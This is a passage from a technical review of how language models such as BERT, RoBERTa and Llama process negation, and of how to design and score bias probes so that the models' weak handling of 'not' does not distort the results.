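The largest gain was on NevIR, a search test in which two queries differ by a negation and each has its own correct document. The model must rank the two documents correctly for both queries, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The original MPNet scored only 8.1%. A model that ignores negation ranks the documents the same way for both queries, so it always gets one wrong. After the extra training, the score was 40.6%. The training also lowered ordinary search performance from 43.1 to 35.8, though the average over 56 general data sets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1.

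Truong and colleagues did not test how models fill in blanks, so the evidence that retraining improves completions comes from BERTNOT and from Rezaei and Blanco. Both used the same collection of negated facts.

None of the three studies tried templates about social groups, where the training could overcorrect. In "A robin is not a [MASK]", the model should lower the probability of the original completion. But in "[MASK] is not a nurse", the right probabilities are close to the model's usual balance between "he" and "she". A model that has learned to avoid whatever it would have predicted without "not" might favor "he", which would look like a new bias.

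### Attention to the negation word

The retraining results show what BERT can learn, but they don't explain how the released model processes "not". One way to find out is to look at its attention heads. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For each word, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across the words in the text, and these weights determine how much information from each of them goes into that word's representation.

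Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, tested whether any of BERT's attention heads links a negation to its scope, the part of the sentence that it reverses. They counted a head as placing a word in the scope if that word gave its largest attention weight to the negation word. They scored each head against human annotations of Sherlock Holmes stories using F1, which combines the share of selected words that were correct with the share of scope words that the head found.

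| Model | Average head | Best head |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.0 | 53.8 |
| BERT-large | 5.9 | 41.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12.1 | 31.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.4 | 32.3 |

BERT-base's best head, the fourth in layer 8, was also its best on a collection of reviews, so its score isn't just luck. But placing every word in the negation's scope gives an F1 of 50.7, nearly matching that head and beating the best heads of the other three models. Zhao and Bethard's conclusion that all four models have heads that beat simple baselines holds only for baselines that always attend to a word at a fixed distance.

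They then trained the models to mark the scope of negations. As a control, they trained other copies to memorise arbitrary labels for words. In BERT-base, the best head's F1 rose to 67.7 after the negation training and stayed at 53.1 after the control. The average head improved more after the negation training than after the control only in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, so the larger models may represent scope in another way.

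That fits the results for RoBERTa-large. It had the clearest success in the two-sentence tests of Kletz and colleagues, although its best head scores only 32.3. How strongly a head attends to "not" is therefore a poor guide to whether "not" changes the completion.

### What a single word's representation reveals about "not"

Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, took one word at random from each of 80,000 sentences, half of which contained "not". They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from that word's representation whether "not" was elsewhere in the sentence. Its accuracy was between 72.1% and 76.6% for both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, against 50% for guessing. So the representations of other words in a sentence contain some information about whether "not" is present.

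The trace was slightly stronger inside the scope of the negation than outside it, by about 3 points in all four models at equal distances from "not". Another probe predicted whether a hidden word was of the "any" kind, which usually needs a negation, or of the "some" kind. It did better inside the scope than outside it, by between 1.4 points (RoBERTa-base) and 8.7 points (RoBERTa-large).

The scope of a negation is often the same as its clause, so these results may reflect which words share a clause rather than negation scope itself. A control experiment on RoBERTa-large supports this simpler explanation. Kletz and colleagues repeated the first probe with "house", "often", "big" and "wrote" in place of "not". The probes detected these words about as well as "not", with accuracies from 75.2% to 81.2%. They were also 1.1 to 5.5 points more accurate inside the word's own clause, compared with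 2.6 points for "not".

A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The representation of "robin" in "A robin is not a [MASK]" may well record that "not" is nearby while the prediction at the blank depends almost entirely on "robin".

### Competing mechanisms in decoders

Researchers find out which information affects a network's output by changing its internal states and checking whether the output changes. Two 2026 analyses did this for recent decoders.

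Zhou and colleagues found that adding a negation nearly always shifts the odds between two answers in the right direction, yet the wrong answer often remains more likely. To see why, they restricted attention in a model's later layers so that the position predicting the next word could attend only to itself and the first token. Attention in those layers could then no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt. The table shows how often each model preferred the right answer to a negated prompt under this restriction.

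| Model | Unchanged | Late attention switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Removing part of the network improved the answers in every model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some parts handle the negation correctly, but attention in the middle-to-late layers overrides them by promoting words associated with the prompt, such as "frog" for "An animal that is not an amphibian". The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured the gains. About a third of the answers remained wrong.

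Researchers have traced how Llama 3.1 and Mistral process negation when they handle it correctly. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the word it negates. Around layer 14 of Llama 3.1, attention passes on a representation of the whole negated phrase, which promotes suitable alternatives, such as "solid" for "not gas". The same layers also suppress words related to "gas", but less often. OLMo 2's developers released versions from different stages of training. Across these versions, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on and then partly recovered, so the tendency to favour associated words seems to arise during pre-training.

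Yoon and colleagues gave a somewhat different account in October 2026, based mostly on Gemma 3 12B. They found that a negation shifts the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting this shift brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift makes some attention heads retrieve the original answer less strongly, makes others promote the general type of answer, and makes certain neurons promote a favourite answer of that type, which might be "Paris" for a question about a capital. The model often fails when the favourite is the answer it has to avoid, because it doesn't reliably check for this.

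A comparison of successes and failures suggests that the model corrects for negation in both, but sometimes too weakly. One head's attention to the words that lead to the original answer fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its original answer. Doubling the negation's effect on the selected neurons changed about 41% of the failed answers.

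Yoon and colleagues used this finding to design a training method that corrects the model more strongly when it is more confident in its original answer. The method raised the share of answers that changed under negation from 58.1% to 96.6% on the kind of question used in training, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on other kinds. More than 97% of the changed answers were still of the right type.

A study of a smaller decoder, GPT-2 Small, is less conclusive. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) found that a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 affected the model's response to negation. Switching them off weakened that response on the researchers' own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside test set, so it is unclear what these heads do.

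No published study appears to have shown that BERT has working negation components that later layers override. The decoder studies did not include a masked language model, and BERT could equally be failing because it never computes the effect of "not" strongly enough. Switching off attention in the later layers at the [MASK] position would directly test whether those layers override negation.

The closest causal evidence for BERT comes from Geiger and colleagues. They described a simple procedure for their sentence pairs, which works out how the two swapped words are related and reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not". When they altered BERT-base's internal representations, its answers changed as the procedure predicts on large subsets of the pairs. But this BERT-base had already been trained on negated pairs, and the version without that training got 97.8% of them wrong.

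## How to score a negated bias prompt

The retraining studies did not test sentences about social groups, so any bias score for BERT or RoBERTa has to account for the models' weak response to "not". It is usually safest to word the prompt without "not" and compare four sentences instead of two.

### Contrasting both the words and the sentences

In the Fill-Mask Association Test, Bao writes a complete statement with one blank and compares only a few chosen words for that blank. The statement has to specify how the person and the trait are related. "Pleasure" appears near "Peter" in both "It's been a pleasure meeting Peter" and "Peter listens to music for pleasure", but only the first expresses an attitude towards Peter. "I [MASK] Peter", with "like" and "dislike" as the options, removes the ambiguity.

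The basic measure is the log probability ratio of a word *w* in two versions of the sentence, A and B:

$$\mathrm{LPR}(w) = \log P(w \mid A) - \log P(w \mid B)$$

Bao then compares this ratio between the option words. Both comparisons are necessary because BERT models may give "like" more probability than "dislike" for most things. Suppose a model gives "like" 0.20 and "dislike" 0.01 in "I [MASK] roses", and 0.10 and 0.01 in "I [MASK] wasps" (the numbers are invented). Even for wasps, "like" is 10 times as probable as "dislike", so that sentence alone would suggest a bias in favour of wasps. The log ratios are 3.00 for roses and 2.30 for wasps, and the difference of 0.69 shows that the model favours roses over wasps.

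Across 12 models from the BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT families, including two trained on tweets, flowers scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than insects with "like" and "dislike", but 0.08 higher with "notice" and "ignore". The gap between European American and African American first names was 0.50 with "like" and "dislike" and −0.60 with "notice" and "ignore". So the models respond to which verb is in the blank. That doesn't mean they handle negation well, since they could have learned separately which things people write "dislike" about.

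The test's scores also tracked employment data. Bao scored 50 occupations with four sentences such as "The [MASK] works as a nurse", and the scores, averaged over all 12 models, had a correlation of 0.74 with the share of men in each occupation in the United States. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single model was only 0.28, compared with 0.82 for the 12-model average. But averaging can't remove an error that the models share, and nine of the 12 learned from Wikipedia and the same collection of books. If they all respond weakly to "not", so will their average.

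Bao's sentences mostly avoid the problem by expressing the contrast in ordinary words rather than with "not". One exception is a study of how strict American social norms have been since 1800, where the model fills in a year. One of its six phrase pairs is "could tolerate deviant behaviors" and "could not tolerate deviant behaviors". A model that ignored "not" would give the same years for both, so this pair would add nothing to the result. The published trend towards looser norms combines all six pairs.

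### A stereotype and its opposite

Stepanova and colleagues use the same double comparison for decoders. They took stereotypes in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, and used two language models to write paraphrases and opposites. Native speakers accepted more than nine in ten of a sample. Each test then has four sentences, two groups with an attribute and the same two groups with its opposite. The Llama 3.1 scores given earlier fit into such a table:

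| Group | "are good at math" | "are bad at math" |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |
| Boys minus girls | −0.33 | −0.48 |

Taken alone, the two columns imply opposite biases. To resolve such contradictions, Stepanova and colleagues subtract one difference from the other. If *x* is a group's score with the attribute and *y* its score with the opposite, the difference of differences is

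$$B = (x_{\text{boys}} - x_{\text{girls}}) - (y_{\text{boys}} - y_{\text{girls}}) = -0.33 - (-0.48) = 0.15$$

The positive result means that Llama links boys with "good", relative to girls. Llama scores both attributes higher after "Girls", and the subtraction removes this overall difference. The result shows a slight form of the usual stereotype, which the "good" column alone seemed to contradict.

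The sign is useful for a single stereotype but awkward when averaging many, because opposite results cancel. For averages, they recommend a score based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the group reveals about the attribute. For each of *K* groups, the two scores become a probability *q* that the attribute follows and not its opposite:

$$q_g = \frac{e^{x_g}}{e^{x_g} + e^{y_g}}$$

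The uncertainty about which of the two follows is called the entropy, *H*, and it is 1 bit when both are equally likely. The score is the entropy at $\bar q$, the average of *q* over the groups, minus the average of the groups' own entropies:

$$I = H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g} H(q_g), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

In the Llama example, *q* is 0.527 for boys and 0.490 for girls, and *I* is about 0.001 bits. *I* ranges from 0, when the groups have the same *q*, to 1. A split of 45% against 55% gives only 0.007 bits, so the score is better for comparing models than for judging one stereotype. Because the score can't be negative, random variation in wording pushes it upwards, so a small positive average is weak evidence of bias.

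Neither score is very consistent across paraphrases. Stepanova and colleagues split the paraphrases of each stereotype into random halves and ranked the stereotypes by strength using each half. The average rank correlation between the halves was 0.62 for mutual information and 0.63 to 0.68 for two versions of the difference of differences.

Their opposites avoid "not" where possible, but when a stereotype already contains a negation, the opposite does too, so "do not understand" becomes "do not struggle with". The two sentences then match grammatically, but the result still depends on how the model handles "not". A model that associates older people with struggling with technology and ignores "not" would favour "Older people do not struggle with technology" over "Older people do not understand technology", and the difference of differences would point away from the stereotype the model has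 learned. The mutual information would stay the same because it has no sign. Where possible, it is better to reword both sentences without a negation, for instance as "find technology confusing" and "find technology easy".

### Using "not" for the second comparison

Some attributes have no opposite. No job is the opposite of "nurse", for example, so a researcher may be tempted to use "is a nurse" and "is not a nurse" as the two columns of the four-sentence table. In a masked language model, the blank can hold the group word, and each cell is then the probability of "she" or "he" in one of two sentences. Each cell comes from one prediction, so no adjustment for length is needed.

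The table below uses invented probabilities for three models in which "she" and "he" are equally common overall. The log ratio is the logarithm of P("she") / P("he").

| Model | "She" and "he", affirmed | "She" and "he", negated | Log ratio, affirmed | Log ratio, negated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "not" | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.10 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Reverses its preference | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.50 | 1.61 | −1.61 | 3.22 |
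| Returns to near balance | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.29, 0.30 | 1.61 | −0.03 | 1.64 |

All three models associate nurses with women equally strongly in the affirmed sentence, but their differences range from 0 to 3.22. The model that ignores "not" scores 0, the same as a model with no stereotype. Subtracting the negated log ratio therefore hides the stereotype in the models that handle negation worst, so researchers should publish both log ratios with the difference. A difference of 0 with an affirmed log ratio of 1.61 suggests that the model ignores "not", though it could also mean that the model prefers "she" in every sentence of this form.

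The highest score isn't the best one either. For an uncommon job, the right answer to the negated sentence is near balance, so the model that reverses its preference overreacts, and its score is twice as high as a result. If a share *a* of women and a share *b* of men have the job, an ideal model's difference is

$$\log\frac{a}{b} - \log\frac{1-a}{1-b} = \log\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}$$

If 1 in 50 women and 1 in 500 men are nurses, as before, this is 2.32. The overall frequencies of "he" and "she" cancel out because they affect both sentences equally.

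Nearly all of the 2.32 comes from the affirmed sentence. When a trait is rare, a correct negated sentence just reproduces the model's usual balance between the two pronouns. Kurita and colleagues already measure that balance with "[MASK] is a [MASK]", which doesn't require the model to process "not". So for most occupations, dividing by this prior gives the same information with less risk, unless the group words are so rare that the prior is unreliable.

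### What subtracting a negated question does in practice

Li and colleagues tried this kind of subtraction on masked language models and on question-answering models built from them. Their sentences mentioned two people and gave no clue to the answer, as in "John got off the flight to visit Mary. [MASK] was a senator." They also swapped the order of the names, because the models' answers often depended on which name came first.

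For a version of RoBERTa-base with further training on question answering, one example gave these scores:

| Text | Question | Gerald | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald lives in the same city with Jennifer. | Who was a hunter? | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Gerald lives in the same city with Jennifer. | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Jennifer lives in the same city with Gerald. | Who was a hunter? | 0.54 | 0.45 |
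| Jennifer lives in the same city with Gerald. | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Gerald's average is 0.40 for the affirmed question and 0.235 for the negated one, a difference of about 0.16. Jennifer's averages are 0.59 and 0.74, a difference of −0.15. The final score is half the gap between these differences, about 0.16 in favour of Gerald as the hunter. The paper prints 0.31, which leaves out the halving in its formula. Someone who asked only the affirmed question in the first order would conclude that the model prefers Jennifer.

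The question uses "never" because Li and colleagues found that models recognised "never" and antonyms much better than "not". The models still did poorly. If the answer flips correctly, one person's probability in the affirmed sentence should equal the other's in the negated one. For the five released masked language models, the two differed by 0.25 to 0.31 on average, although the average probability of a name was only 0.17 to 0.25. RoBERTa did no better than BERT. Part of the gap comes from the models' preference for one position, which the measure doesn't separate out.

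A flip is also a reasonable target only if exactly one of the two people fits the description. Most pairs of people contain no senator, so "was never a senator" should make the two names nearly equally likely.

The subtraction may also affect comparisons between models. A model that ignores the negation scores zero whatever stereotypes it has learned, so a low score could reflect either weaker stereotypes or weaker handling of "never". This ambiguity applies to the finding that, after further training, DistilBERT was among the least biased models and larger models tended to be more biased.

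### Removing a shift that affects every job

The four-sentence table has another weakness when the second comparison is between wording with and without "not". Adding "not" may favour one pronoun regardless of the job, as it seems to have done in many of Touileb's tests. In the earlier invented example, a model favoured "she" by 8 to 1 for nurses and "he" by 6 to 1 for engineers, and the wording "does not work as" multiplied the odds of "he" by 1.5 for both. The difference in log odds is then 0.41 for each job, so the score would wrongly link both to women.

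Comparing the jobs with each other fixes this. The nurse's difference minus the engineer's is zero, which correctly shows that "not" had no effect specific to either job. If the model had instead returned both jobs to a usual balance of 2 to 1 for "he", the differences would be 2.77 for the nurse and −1.10 for the engineer, a gap of 3.87. Bao makes a similar correction for the affirmed sentences by standardising the scores of all 50 occupations within each model and sentence, which removes any preference they all share.

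The correction needs a varied list of jobs. If the list contained only jobs that the model associates with women, subtracting the average would also remove part of the stereotype.

### Testing the model on neutral sentences first

Before using "not" in a probe about people, a researcher can test whether the model responds to it in sentences with known answers. One option is the Self-Contained Negation Test, which BERT-base fails almost completely. A test closer to the probe would use the same layout, such as "[MASK] is a bird" and "[MASK] is not a bird", and compare "robin" with "salmon" using the same difference of log ratios. Every robin is a bird and no salmon is, so here the model's preference should fully reverse. If the differences are close to zero over a large set of such sentences, the model's answers to negated bias prompts mean little, and only the affirmed prompts are worth scoring.

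Stepanova and colleagues ran a comparable check on their opposites. They took 12 pairs, such as "hot" and "cold", from a collection of features people had listed for everyday things, and tested whether the models' probabilities matched each thing with the right word, as in "The oven is hot". All nine model versions did well overall. They separated "warm" from "cool" less clearly, but the items for that pair included a house and a bed, which people would also find hard to sort.

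A model that passes a neutral test may still mishandle "not" in a sentence about women or engineers, where a strong stereotype may be harder to override. The test also can't be used to determine the right answer to a bias prompt, which depends on how common the trait is in each group. Failing the test isn't evidence of whether the model has learned a stereotype.

### Varying the template

A score based on one wording can mislead even if the model handles "not" well. When Seshadri and colleagues reworded their template about character traits in four ways, the share of positive traits that RoBERTa-base associated with men had a standard deviation of 34.5 percentage points. If the rewordings were a random sample of possible wordings, their average would have a standard error of about 17 points, and reducing this to 5 points would take nearly 50 wordings.

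A second comparison, between positive and negative traits, reduces this problem with much less effort. The share of positive traits associated with men changed by 60 points when the wording changed from "was" to "can be described as". The gap between the positive and negative shares changed by only 8 points, from −4 to 3, because the wording shifted both shares together.

Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, found something similar in RoBERTa-large. They applied Kurita and colleagues' association score to seven masked language models, using 94 pairs of gendered words and lists of personality and character traits. When they scored only positive traits, RoBERTa-large linked serenity more closely with female words (−1.00). When they added the opposite traits, with the sign of their scores reversed, the score shrank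 to −0.08. For extroversion it went from −0.76 to −0.07. Of the nine trait groups, only resourcefulness kept a clear bias.

One explanation is that the model favours female words for both a trait and its opposite, as Llama does with math. But the analysis gives more weight to sentences the model finds more likely, and those with negative traits were mostly much more likely. The combined score may therefore mainly reflect the negative traits, which is close to the explanation Shrestha and colleagues prefer. A four-sentence table should weight all four sentences equally. If a negated sentence counted for less than its affirmed partner because it was less natural, a general preference for one group would no longer cancel out.

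The choice of template mattered even more in BERT-large. With templates such as "my mother is cautious", the bias score for empathy was 2.49 in favour of male words. With templates that included the word "personality", as in "my father possesses a cautious personality", it was 0.07. For emotional stability, the scores were 2.50 and 0.28.

To handle such variation, Shrestha and colleagues fit a statistical model that gives each template and each trait word its own baseline, so that a template with generally high scores doesn't distort the comparison. They also estimate how much of the variation in scores gender explains, since a difference can be statistically significant and still tiny. However, the statistical model assumes the same gender difference for every template, although in the BERT-large results the difference varies greatly between kinds of template. Letting it vary by template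 would give a more realistic range of uncertainty. In a negated probe, the effect of "not" should also be allowed to vary by template.

More templates can't correct an error that all of them share, such as a weak response to "not".

### Groups that writers rarely name

Naming a group can also distort a score. Kohankhaki and colleagues trained RoBERTa and several decoders to label text as positive, neutral or negative, then inserted words for six racial groups into fixed templates. Many of the models mislabelled positive or neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than the average for all groups. RoBERTa did this on neutral job descriptions such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". Decoders that classified the text from a prompt, without extra training, gave similar results.

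Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest that these models' apparent prejudice against White people comes from markedness, the habit of naming a characteristic only when it differs from what readers assume. American writers often mention that a president is Black but rarely that one is White, so "White president" is unusual text, and a model may treat it strangely for that reason alone. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

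A bias probe for occupations has the same difficulty, since "male nurse" is a common phrase and "female nurse" is less common. Pronouns avoid most of it, because an English sentence about one person often needs "he" or "she" anyway. For race, a researcher can compare the "Black" and "White" versions with an unlabelled one, such as "The president is honest". If the scores for the "White" and unlabelled versions differ sharply, the label is probably affecting the score. However, the unlabelled sentence isn't a perfect stand-in for one about a White president, because it could refer to anyone.

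The four-sentence table cancels the effect of a label only when that effect is the same in both columns. If "White" lowers the scores of "is honest" and "is dishonest" by the same amount, the difference of differences doesn't change. But if "White" is especially unusual next to one of the attributes, part of its effect remains and looks like a stereotype. Negated sentences make this more likely, because "The White president is not honest" combines an unusual label with a denial of something nobody has suggested.
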